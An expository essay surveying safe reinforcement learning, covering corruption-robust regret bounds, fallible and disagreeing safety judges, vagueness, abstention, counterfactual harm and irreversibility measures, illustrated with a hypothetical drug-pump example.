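Another line of work allows arbitrary errors but measures their total amount, C. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let an adversary control the rewards and transitions in C episodes, without the learner knowing C. Standard algorithms can suffer lasting damage if the corruption comes while they are still exploring. The worst-case regret of Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm over T episodes is of order (1 + C)√T + C², leaving out other factors. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the C√T term. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then reached √T + C, which matches the known lower bound. Their method runs several algorithms side by side, each designed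 for a different guess about C, and shifts between them based on their results.

For a million episodes and C = 1,000, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues exceeds two million, which is more than the learner could lose. The bound of Wei and colleagues is 2,000, or 0.2% of the maximum reward. If corruption affects a fixed share of the data, as in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), C grows in proportion to T, so an additive bound also grows linearly.

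Similar results exist for safety costs. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, let the costs change from episode to episode and define C as the total distance from some fixed set of rewards and costs. This models a drifting danger or standard better than it models a false record, because the learner has to meet the current limits. Their algorithm keeps both the regret and the total violation to order √T + C, counting violations so that safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. No learner can keep both sublinear if an adversary controls the costs completely, and the bound is consistent with this because C can then be as large as T.

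*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated choices among fixed options. Here C counts only changes in the constraints, however much the rewards vary. If the learner sees the costs and losses of every option after each step, regret and violation are both of order √T + C. If it sees only those of the option it chose, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. With a million steps and C = 1,000, that regret bound is again too large to guarantee anything.

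*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one human comparison per episode between its own trajectory and a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest answers and may flip up to C of them. The learner tries to improve the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, which is closer to avoiding catastrophe than improving the overall average. Its algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about poorly understood kinds of behaviour, where one false label would do the most damage. The corruption adds a term of order C/α to the regret, so each flipped label can add up to a hundred times as much regret when the learner targets the worst 1% of outcomes as when it targets the overall average.

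### Why one flipped verdict can be enough

These bounds add the corruption to the regret, as if each false label could increase the loss by only a fixed amount. That is reasonable when every episode has a limited reward and the next one starts afresh, as Lykouris and colleagues assume, but not when a single mistake cannot be undone.

Suppose an agent faces Kosoy's two environments, in which either a or b leads to the trap, and may ask the judge once which action is safe. An adversary may flip one verdict, so C = 1. If the judge answers "a", either a is safe, or b is safe and the adversary flipped the answer. The agent has the same information in both cases, so by the argument from Kosoy's example, its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them. For a million steps, that is at least 500,000, while √T + C is only 1,001.

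The agent can avoid this loss if it is allowed to ask the judge 2C + 1 times before it acts, because the majority of the answers must then be right. Whether a total budget of errors is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on whether the agent can check a verdict before relying on it. In Ni and Lai's protocol the agent can't check, because each trajectory receives only one label.

The algorithms for corrupted safety costs also handle uncertainty in a dangerous way. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues widen the margin of error for each cost by about C/N after N observations, because false data can shift an average by that much. Their algorithm then assumes the lowest cost within the margin, so that it doesn't exclude the best policy. A learner that must never cause a catastrophe has to assume the highest cost, and may then find nothing it can safely do unless it knows a safe policy at the start.

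### Making a fallible judge safer

One remedy is to condemn more than seems necessary. Suppose the judge estimates each three-dose total with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half a unit. If it condemns estimates above 4.5, it passes a harmful total of 5 about 16% of the time and condemns a permitted total of 4 equally often. If it condemns estimates above 3.5, it passes a total of 5 only 0.13% of the time, but it condemns a total of 4 about 84% of the time, so the pump loses most of its best treatments. The stricter threshold also protects only against errors in the estimate. If a nurse has loaded a double-strength vial, doses logged as 1,1,1 amount to 6 units, but the judge estimates the total from the log, so it still passes them 84% of the time.

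Labeling whole segments can make a policy cautious as a side effect. Chirra and colleagues prove that, given enough correct labels, a policy that is safe by the costs their algorithm RLSF learns is also safe by the true costs. This guarantee can survive random mistakes. If the evaluator labels as unsafe more than half of the segments that contain an unsafe step, that step still appears more often in segments labeled unsafe than in those labeled safe, and with enough data RLSF classifies it correctly. But if the evaluator always overlooks the step, RLSF classifies it as safe.

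Asking the judge about the same history several times and taking the majority answer is the easiest protection against independent errors. The number of answers needed rises steeply near the boundary, where each answer is close to a coin toss. If the judge is wrong 49% of the time about some history, the learner needs about 6,800 independent answers before the majority is right with 95% probability. Asking the same doctor again may not give an independent answer, since she may remember the case or repeat the same reasoning.

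Cross-checking uses judges who rely on different evidence, such as a doctor who reads the log and a laboratory that tests the patient's blood. If each misses 1% of overdoses for unrelated reasons, both miss 0.01%, but if they miss the same ones, the second judge catches no additional overdoses. If their errors are independent, letting either judge condemn a history roughly doubles the false alarms, to 2,000 per million histories in the earlier example. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to about one per million but raises the share of missed overdoses to about 2%.

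A learner can also keep a confidence set of rules that the judge might be applying. Bennett and colleagues do this, assuming that the judge never errs. To allow for up to C errors, the learner could discard a rule only after C + 1 verdicts contradict it, so that the true rule always survives. It would then take an action only if all the remaining rules agree that the action is safe. For the pump with seven possible limits and C = 1, finding the limit takes six verdicts if the judge makes no mistake and at most seven if it makes one, compared with three when the learner can assume that the judge never errs.

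The learner must know a limit on the judge's errors in advance. Diochnos describes how to estimate one from data when the errors are random, but an adversary can behave well until the estimate is complete. Wei and colleagues try several algorithms, each with a different guess about C, but this doesn't solve the problem here because an algorithm that guesses too low may cause the catastrophe during its turn.

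A confidence set can even protect against a blind spot if it includes the possibility of one. Suppose the designers suspect that the judge can't recognise overdoses in patients with kidney disease. The learner can then keep some rules under which the judge's approval of those patients' histories isn't evidence of safety, and avoid such histories until a blood test or another source confirms that they are safe. These patients may get no treatment in the meantime. If the designers suspect a blind spot everywhere, the no-free-lunch argument applies and the learner can't rely on any verdict. If they suspect none, the learner treats the judge's failure to flag an overdose in a patient with kidney disease as proof of safety.

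## Unclear boundaries and judges who disagree

A judge can only be wrong if there is a right answer. The examples so far had one because they set the pump's limit at a total of 4 units for any three consecutive doses. Real harms seldom have such an exact limit. If no fact settles whether a history is catastrophic, it is a borderline case, and neither more verdicts nor better judges will bring the learner closer to a right answer.

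### A series with no obvious place to stop

Suppose the pump can measure doses to a hundredth of a unit, and doctors agree only that a three-dose total of 0 is harmless and a total of 6 is catastrophic. There are 599 other totals between them. Each is worse than the one before by an amount nobody can detect, yet the two ends clearly differ.

Philosophers call this a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something into a heap, which would mean a million grains aren't a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument requires that the values be ordered in a way that matters to the word, that neighbouring values differ only slightly, and that the word apply at one end but not at the other. The pump's totals meet all three conditions. A doctor who passes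 0.00, and then passes every total that seems no different from the one before, ends up passing 6.00.

A reward-seeking agent has a motive to lead her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wearing an electrical device with 1,001 settings. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, and he ends in pain he would not have accepted for any amount of money. A pump can climb in the same way if its judge compares each treatment only with the previous one, so the judge has to compare each treatment with the start of the series.

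The order of the questions may also affect the verdict. On one account in the *Sorites Paradox* entry, a speaker who switches answers partway through a series of cases also becomes inclined to reclassify the cases just before the switch. A doctor who accepts a total of 4.10 and then condemns 4.11 may then condemn 4.10 as well. Her verdict would depend on what the learner asked earlier, so it would no longer be a function C of the history alone.

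### What kind of judge each theory suggests

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, one total in the series is the last harmless one, and vagueness is ignorance of which one it is, so the methods for fallible judges still apply. A doctor can know that a total is harmless only if slightly larger totals are harmless too, so a judge who passes only what she knows to be harmless leaves a margin below the boundary. The theory keeps ordinary two-valued logic, but even its supporters grant that hidden sharp boundaries are hard to believe in.

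Supervaluationists hold that no fact fixes the boundary, but that some ways of drawing it are admissible. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of them. If any limit from 3.5 to 4.5 is admissible, a total of 3 is harmless, 5 is catastrophic and 4 is neither. This suggests a panel of precise judges, one for each admissible limit, which gives a verdict only when all agree.

Degree theorists hold that "this history is catastrophic" can be more or less true, which suggests a judge who gives a score between 0 and 1. Someone then has to justify the scores. Some histories may also be impossible to rank against each other, such as a long mild overdose and a short severe one.

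A common objection to the panel is that it replaces one questionable boundary with two. If a difference of a hundredth of a unit can't make a treatment catastrophic, why should it turn a harmless treatment into a borderline one? This is a serious problem for a theory of what words mean, but it matters less for a protocol, because a hospital can start its borderline region at 3.5 without claiming that the meaning of "catastrophic" changes there.

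But the hospital's choice of limit has large effects. In the six-dose episodes, the best pump under a limit of k earns k/6, which is 0.58 for a limit of 3.5 and 0.75 for 4.5. A pump that maximises reward will operate exactly at whatever limit the hospital sets, so it will produce the borderline cases that people can usually avoid in conversation.

### Scores and what they trade away

Suppose the judge gives each run a severity score based on its highest three-dose total. The score is 0 for totals up to 3, rises steadily to 1 at a total of 5, and stays at 1 above that. A learner that sees a score of 0.4 can tell it is getting close, which it could not tell from a plain "harmless". But if the learner may act only when the severity is at most 0.5, the total again has a sharp limit of 4.

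The hospital could instead limit the expected severity, say to 0.01 per patient. The pump can meet this limit by giving every patient a total of 3.02 in each block of three doses, for an average reward of 0.503. It can also meet the limit by giving 99% of patients a total of 3 per block and the remaining 1% only doses of 2. This earns 0.505, so a learner that maximizes reward would choose it over the first policy and give one patient in a hundred the largest possible overdose.

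This happens because the score stops rising at 1, so giving more drug beyond that point doesn't increase the learner's penalty. If the severity above a total of 3 were (total − 3)²/4 with no cap, the largest overdose would score 2.25. The best pump would then give everyone a total of 3.2 and earn 0.533. Someone has to choose the shape of the scale, and that choice determines whether a few patients suffer severely or many suffer slightly.

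Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one score per episode, from 0 to K − 1. The learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and a list of features φ(τ) for each trajectory τ. The probability of score i is

P(i | τ) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

where the weights wᵢ are unknown. The algorithm estimates the weights from past scores, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and follows the policy with the highest resulting expected score. Over N episodes, its regret is of order √N, apart from logarithmic factors, as in Chatterji and colleagues' analysis of "good" and "bad" labels.

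That guarantee concerns the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 3 and 0 means catastrophe. A pump that always scores 2 has the same average as one that scores 3 in two-thirds of episodes and 0 in the rest. The two are equally good by the theorem's standard, although the second causes a catastrophe in a third of episodes.

Like Chatterji and colleagues' bound, this one is weakest for reliable judges. It contains a factor of exp(8B), where B limits the size of the weights. If a judge scoring on four levels gives the best trajectory the lowest score only once in a thousand times, B must be about 11.6, and the factor exceeds 10⁴⁰. The proof also assumes that a matrix built from the features is invertible, but as defined it never is, because adding the same list of numbers to every wᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The standard repair is to fix one of the wᵢ at zero.

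Elahi and colleagues ran simulations on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent collected coins and had to avoid a dangerous square. They replaced the theoretical bonus with a simpler one. The agent learned a good policy with either four or six levels, but it learned more slowly when some of the scores were random.

### When the judge may say "unsure"

An abstaining judge has three possible verdicts: catastrophic, harmless and unsure. Suppose she calls totals up to 3.5 harmless and totals above 4.5 catastrophic, and is unsure in between. If the learner treats "unsure" as forbidden, the best pump earns 0.58. If it treats "unsure" as allowed, the best pump earns 0.75 by working at the very top of the unsure range.

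The learner can also ask again, which helps if the judge is unsure because she lacks information. For example, if she doesn't know whether a nurse loaded a double-strength vial, someone can check. But if the history is a borderline case, a second doctor with the same facts can't give a better answer. The learner may not ask less often over time either, because the most rewarding treatments are the ones the judge is unsure about or close to them.

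Forbidding everything the judge is unsure about can leave the pump with no permitted dose. Suppose the pump must give 1 or 2 whole units at every step, and the judge passes totals up to 3, is unsure about 4 and condemns anything higher. If "unsure" is allowed, the pump can repeat 2,1,1. If it is forbidden, the pump must give 1 forever. An opening dose of 2 gets a clear pass, and so does a 1 after it, but the third dose then brings the total to at least 4. Forbidding "unsure" therefore makes the opening 2 a point of no return, two steps before the total reaches 4.

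If she is also unsure about a total of 3, no policy is permitted, because any third dose brings the total to at least 3. This happens even though she has condemned no total below 5. Each verdict of "unsure" makes it harder for the pump to find a permitted action at each step.

A learner that predicts the judge's verdicts can abstain too, and leave the decision to a person or a cautious default. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which each input is either drawn at random from a fixed distribution or chosen by an adversary, who may choose most of them. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, then receives the correct label, which follows a fixed rule from a known class even on the adversary's inputs. A wrong prediction always counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was random.

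A learner that can abstain can keep both its mistakes and its wrongful abstentions few relative to the number of steps T, even for the threshold rules on which an adversary could otherwise force endless mistakes. For these and other classes of VC dimension 1, it can guarantee at most about 2T^α mistakes and T^(1−α)·log T wrongful abstentions, for any chosen α between 0 and 1. Over a million steps with α = 1/2, the bounds are about 2,000 mistakes and 14,000 wrongful abstentions. Lowering α to 1/4 reduces the bound on mistakes to about 63 but raises the bound on wrongful abstentions to about 437,000.

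Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend this to every class of finite VC dimension d, for a learner that isn't told the distribution. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, for α up to 1/3. These bounds hold when the adversary fixes all the corrupted inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner, they prove similar bounds only for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules. The reactive case is closer to an agent's situation, because an agent's own actions help determine the histories it meets.

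They also prove that some trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions is unavoidable. For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α, some adversary causes, on average, either at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions. If even one mistake could be catastrophic, the relevant case is α = 0, where a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 may have to abstain wrongly on half of all steps.

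A learner that abstains by asking a doctor finds out the answer, but one that abstains by avoiding the action, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, does not. Yu and Blanchard prove nearly the same bounds for this second, censored case, in which the learner gets labels only when it risks a prediction.

The penalty for abstaining also matters. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) sets a penalty of 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention, and measures the learner's regret against the best of N experts. If c is below 1/2, the best possible regret is of order log N/(1 − 2c), however long the run lasts. Without abstention, it is of order √(T log N) over T steps. For 1,000 experts and a million steps, these expressions are about 35 with c = 0.4 and 2,600 without abstention. Even with c close to 0, the first expression is about 7, which is excellent for a forecaster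 but far too many mistakes if each one is a catastrophe.

### Three doctors and one pump

Suppose three doctors limit the total of three consecutive doses to 3, 4 and 5 units respectively. The pump again gives only whole units, and a dose may be 0.

| Rule | Who must condemn a history | Resulting limit | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Any one doctor | 3 | 1/2 |
| Majority | At least two | 4 | 2/3 |
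| Unanimity | All three | 5 | 5/6 |

Here the doctors differ only in strictness, so a majority vote follows the one in the middle. If they answer the same question with independent errors, a majority vote also removes most of those errors. But suppose one doctor recognises heart damage, another kidney damage and the third dangerous interactions between drugs. Only one of the three then recognises each catastrophe, and the majority passes them all. Specialists therefore each need a veto, although every doctor's false alarms then count too.

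Majorities can also contradict themselves. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Christiano's definition of catastrophe has the same form, since it requires both plausible observations and a catastrophically bad decision. Three doctors might judge one transcript like this:

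| | Plausible observations? | Catastrophically bad decision? | Catastrophic transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. If the panel votes on the reasons, it condemns a transcript that two of its three members consider harmless. If it votes on the verdict, a learner generalising from the panel's reasons receives contradictory data.

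Voting on reasons isn't always the stricter method. Suppose a transcript is catastrophic if it contains either an overdose or a dangerous withdrawal. One doctor sees only an overdose, another sees only a withdrawal, and the third sees neither. A majority then rejects each reason, although two of the three doctors consider the transcript catastrophic.

No voting rule solves the problem completely. List (2009) sets out four conditions in *The theory of judgment aggregation*: the rule accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments, always produces a consistent and complete group judgment, counts all judges equally, and settles every proposition by the same test, using only the judges' opinions on that proposition. List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four if the judges must decide on two separate propositions and on their conjunction. Requiring a larger majority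 can avoid the contradiction, but it leaves some propositions undecided, so the panel becomes an abstaining judge.

List also explains that majorities are at risk exactly when three or more propositions are inconsistent as a set but any smaller selection of them is consistent. The rule that a catastrophic history stays catastrophic causes no trouble, since each possible violation involves only two verdicts. But the rule that the pump must always have a permitted dose does cause trouble. Suppose one doctor permits only a dose of 0, another only 1 and the third only 2. Each doctor leaves the pump an option, but each dose has two doctors against it, so the majority forbids all three. Veto also forbids all three doses, while unanimity permits them all.

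### Optimising against the worst judge

A cautious learner can score each policy by the highest expected severity that any judge gives it, then choose the policy with the lowest score. If sᵢ(h) is the severity that judge i assigns to history h, the learner minimises maxᵢ E[sᵢ(h)]. Suppose each of the last three doctors measures severity as the distance from the dose they would permit. A dose of 1 then scores 1, while doses of 0 and 2 each score 2. The learner gives 1, a compromise it could not have found from the yes-or-no verdicts.

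This criterion gives great power to the most alarmed judge. If one doctor assigns a severity of 2 to every dose, all three doses tie, and the other doctors' opinions no longer count.

The learner can instead maximise reward while keeping every judge's score within a limit, but there may be no policy that meets all the limits. If there is none, Vaskov and colleagues note, an algorithm that raises its penalty until the agent complies becomes unstable, because the penalty never stops growing. They propose penalising only harm that a default policy would have avoided, so that at least the default itself is always acceptable. This also changes the test from how badly off the patient is to whether the patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

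### Worse than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why the comparison matters with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a judge who only counts deaths would rate them equally. But only the second kills people who would have lived without treatment, and they make up 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues define harm as the utility a person loses compared with a default action, here giving no treatment, and have the agent maximise utility minus λ times that harm.

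In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes that action can never cause harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction would not count as having harmed the patient. They instead compare the outcome with a default level of utility. On their account, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level rather than a better one.

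Their definition also covers a death that would have happened anyway. In their example, a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. If we simply compare outcomes, the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by comparing only certain causal paths, but their critics want a principled way to choose those paths.

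People can also disagree about the default level. In the United States, a waiter who gets no tip ends up below the expected level, but in much of Europe he doesn't. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default policy for machines, since using a default level would require a designer to work out a suitable level of utility from the system's possible states and movements.

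Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the comparison with a default action into sequential decisions. For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to a reference action a′ is

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have after action a. The learner maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate. In a small example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Always choosing surgery gives a total outcome of 30, but it leaves patients worse off than medication half of the time. Surgery followed by medication gives 29, with a harm rate of one quarter. Without discounting, the learner prefers the second plan once β exceeds 0.5.

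Li and colleagues note that setting a limit δ on total harm leads to the same policy as penalising harm with a suitable weight β. Using a limit instead of a penalty therefore doesn't remove the trade-off. Their theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best penalised policy, but the latter may itself do considerable harm.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes both Y(a) and Y(a′) for the same patient. The method therefore has to assume a correlation ρ between them, which data cannot determine. Suppose surgery is better than medication by 1 unit on average, and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Two judges who assume different values of ρ can disagree about how many patients the surgery harmed, even if they agree on every recorded fact.

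The researchers tested the method on the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β = 5 and ρ = 0, their policy had an average outcome of 5.11 and a harm rate of 8%. When they repeated the analysis with ρ at 0.5 and 1, their policy's harm rate stayed between 8% and 11%. But the reported harm rate of the policy that ignored harm is identical for all three values of ρ, and under their formula it should change. The results therefore don't show how much the unknown correlation matters.

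A judge of catastrophe who only compares an action's outcome with that of a reference action can be both too strict and too lenient. Such a judge counts a slightly longer headache as harm, yet excuses a death that the reference action would also have caused. The judge can rule out the headache by also requiring a very bad outcome, which the default level of Beckers and colleagues makes possible. Whether to excuse the death depends on whether the judge's purpose is to protect the patient or to assess the agent.

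The reference policy also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues suggest starting from any workable policy and looking for a better one that does little harm relative to the first. If a hospital made each new pump the reference for the next, every version could raise the three-dose total by a hundredth of a unit without measurable harm. After 600 versions, a pump that started at 0 would be giving the maximum dose at every step.

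## Irreversibility as a criterion that needs no judge

Disputes about limits, scales and reference policies arise because someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Some theorists hope to avoid that decision by calling an event catastrophic when nothing can undo it. Whether the agent can return to an earlier situation depends only on how the environment works, so in principle a learner could discover this without asking anyone.

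A small graph is enough to test the idea. A pump stands beside a sealed vial, and there are four states:

- Sealed: the vial is closed and the patient is untreated. The pump can open the vial, which leads to Open.
- Open: the patient receives ordinary treatment. The pump can give a painful overdose, which leads to Pain, or a fatal one, which leads to Dead.
- Pain: the patient is in agony. An antidote leads back to Open and leaves no trace.
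- Dead: nothing leads out of this state.

The pump can also wait in any state, which changes nothing. Most people would call the death a catastrophe and would also forbid the painful overdose, but nobody would object to an open vial.

### Getting back to an earlier state

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover by itself from a crash. They therefore require only that the agent remain able to return to its home state. A policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ, so a higher δ means a safer policy.

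If the home state is Sealed, a pump that has opened the vial can never return to it. Suppose the chance of a recall is 1% at each step. A pump that waits 230 steps before opening the vial then counts as 90% safe, because there is a 90% chance that the recall comes first. It would count as equally safe if it killed the patient immediately after opening the vial.

Under this definition, a trip can be unsafe even when the agent knows that a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of two equally likely worlds with different ways back, where no single return policy works in both. They prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

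A requirement to keep one particular state within reach treats all irreversible acts alike, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let s be the current state, s′ a baseline state for comparison, and R(s; x) the best chance of getting from s to x. The penalty is

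d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| states. Take as the baseline the state the pump would be in if it had waited. Opening the vial puts one state of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 1/4. The fatal dose puts two out of reach, Open and Pain, for a penalty of 1/2. The painful overdose has no penalty, because the pump can still reach everything it could reach before.

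A version of R that discounts slow returns gives the painful overdose a small penalty. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the penalty is about 0.005, a fiftieth of the penalty for opening the vial.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Determining which states are reachable requires a model of the environment. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, instead estimate reachability from recorded experience. They define the reversibility φ(s, a) of an action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to s. As a substitute, they use precedence, which is how often s comes after its successor s′ in runs where both occur.

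*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The glass is always on the table before it is on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back, so either position is about equally likely to come first. In the graph, Sealed always comes before Open, and Open always comes before Dead, so both actions score 0. If the pump keeps alternating between overdose and antidote, the painful overdose scores about 1/2, the value for a fully reversible action.

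Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the chance of return under the policy that produced the data. A low score therefore means that the agent rarely went back, though it may still have been able to. If the recorded pumps never gave the antidote, the painful overdose looks as irreversible as the fatal one. The researchers rule this out by assuming that the agent takes every action in every state with probability greater than some ρ. An action that the agent can undo within K steps then scores at least ρᴷ/2.

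That bound is weak when undoing an action takes many steps. Ferret shows a position in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where undoing one push takes 17 actions. If the player chooses among four moves and picks at random one time in ten, ρ is 0.025 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which no dataset could distinguish from zero.

The method trains a neural network to predict which of two observations came first, and it works well on some tasks. Even an agent that acted at random kept a pole balanced for 50,000 steps once a filter rejected the actions that the network rated irreversible. But the network compares only events within a fixed time window, and *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that it therefore misses ways of reversing an action that take longer. The threshold for rejecting an action also needs retuning for each environment.

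Shaik and Venkataraman add that such a detector can't distinguish harmless rest from permanent entrapment, because a run that stays in Dead or in Sealed looks the same forwards and backwards. Their benchmark labels states with a "reset oracle", which saves the state of a simulator, searches for a way back to the starting situations and restores the saved state. They describe the labels as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels would overstate it if the search missed a way back. Someone also has to write the search routine for each task and decide which situations count as a return.

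### Losing long-run value

Kosoy's formal definition of a trap is about value instead of return. Let V(s, γ) be the highest discounted reward the agent can get from state s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest it can get if it first takes action a. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future, and these values approach limits V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a). An action enters a trap if

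Q⁰(s, a) < V⁰(s)

Suppose the pump receives a reward of 1 per step in Open and 0 elsewhere. V⁰ is 1 in Sealed, Open and Pain, because the pump can reach Open from each and stay there. It is 0 in Dead, so only the fatal dose leads into a trap.

| Measure | Opening the vial | Painful overdose | Fatal overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
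| Precedence score | 0 | About 1/2 | 0 |
| Long-run value lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Eggs, erased harms and missed chances

Opening the vial is irreversible but necessary to the task, like breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the eggs with breaking a vase that the agent could have walked around. A ban on irreversible acts would forbid both. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require an irreversible move. An agent that was merely penalized for such moves solved nearly all the levels, but a strict filter that blocked them would have prevented this. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that irreversibility can even be good, because it can remove a risk permanently. Only the trap criterion handles these cases without a special allowance.

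None of the four measures in the table classifies the painful overdose as a catastrophe. Kosoy's definition misses it because any finite loss vanishes as γ approaches 1. The loss from a thousand steps of agony, for example, is at most 1,000 · (1 − γ). The other measures' results depend on what the state records. In the original pump's nine-state memory, every dose is reversible, because after 2,2,2 two doses of 0 lead back to the starting state. Recording the whole history in the state doesn't help, because a history only grows, which makes every action irreversible. A judge of histories can condemn 2,2,2 without condemning every other dose, and her verdict stands after the pump has returned to its starting state.

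Inaction is a third difficulty. Suppose the drug expires unless the pump opens the vial within ten steps. If the baseline is waiting, relative reachability doesn't penalize the pump for waiting, even at the tenth step. If the state includes the countdown, precedence classifies every step as irreversible, including opening the vial. The trap criterion flags only the tenth wait. But if the drug never expires, no single wait loses any long-run value, so the pump can wait forever, earn no reward and never enter a trap.

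### Whether the reward is a judge

The trap criterion works best on these cases because someone has already specified what matters in the reward function. If the reward is the amount of drug delivered, and the pump can keep running at full speed after the patient dies, then Dead has the highest possible long-run value and the fatal dose is not a trap. In Kosoy's theorem, all the learner's hypotheses share one reward function, so the learner has no uncertainty about what is valuable.

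The definition also does not distinguish small permanent losses from large ones. An injury that lowers every later reward from 1 to 0.99 counts as a trap, just as death does, unless the designer sets a threshold for the size of the loss.

The reward function is therefore a judge in one sense, since it contains somebody's opinion about which outcomes are bad. But specifying it takes less judgment than specifying the function C, because that person only has to rate states. The dynamics then determine which earlier action made the bad states unavoidable. For the minimum-dose pump that starts with 2,2, the second dose is the mistake under the trap criterion, if an overdose ends all reward and the learner knows how the pump works.

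The attainable utility measure avoids choosing a single reward by comparing how well the agent could pursue each of many arbitrary goals before and after an action. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in small test environments avoided side effects even with randomly drawn goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger environments.

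The graph shows why random goals carry some information. If each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the pump settles in the best state it can reach, it averages 0.80 per step from Sealed, where it can reach four states, 0.75 from Open or Pain, and 0.50 from Dead. Opening the vial lowers this average by 0.05 and the fatal dose lowers it by 0.25, but the painful overdose still doesn't change it.

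Another weakness of measures that count states is that the count depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose the pump can move the sealed vial between ten places on a shelf, so that Sealed becomes ten states. Opening the vial then puts ten of the thirteen states out of reach, while killing the patient puts only two out of reach. Under relative reachability, opening the vial is five times as bad as killing the patient. Because people value some states far more than others, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. This brings back human judges, though they rate states instead of histories.

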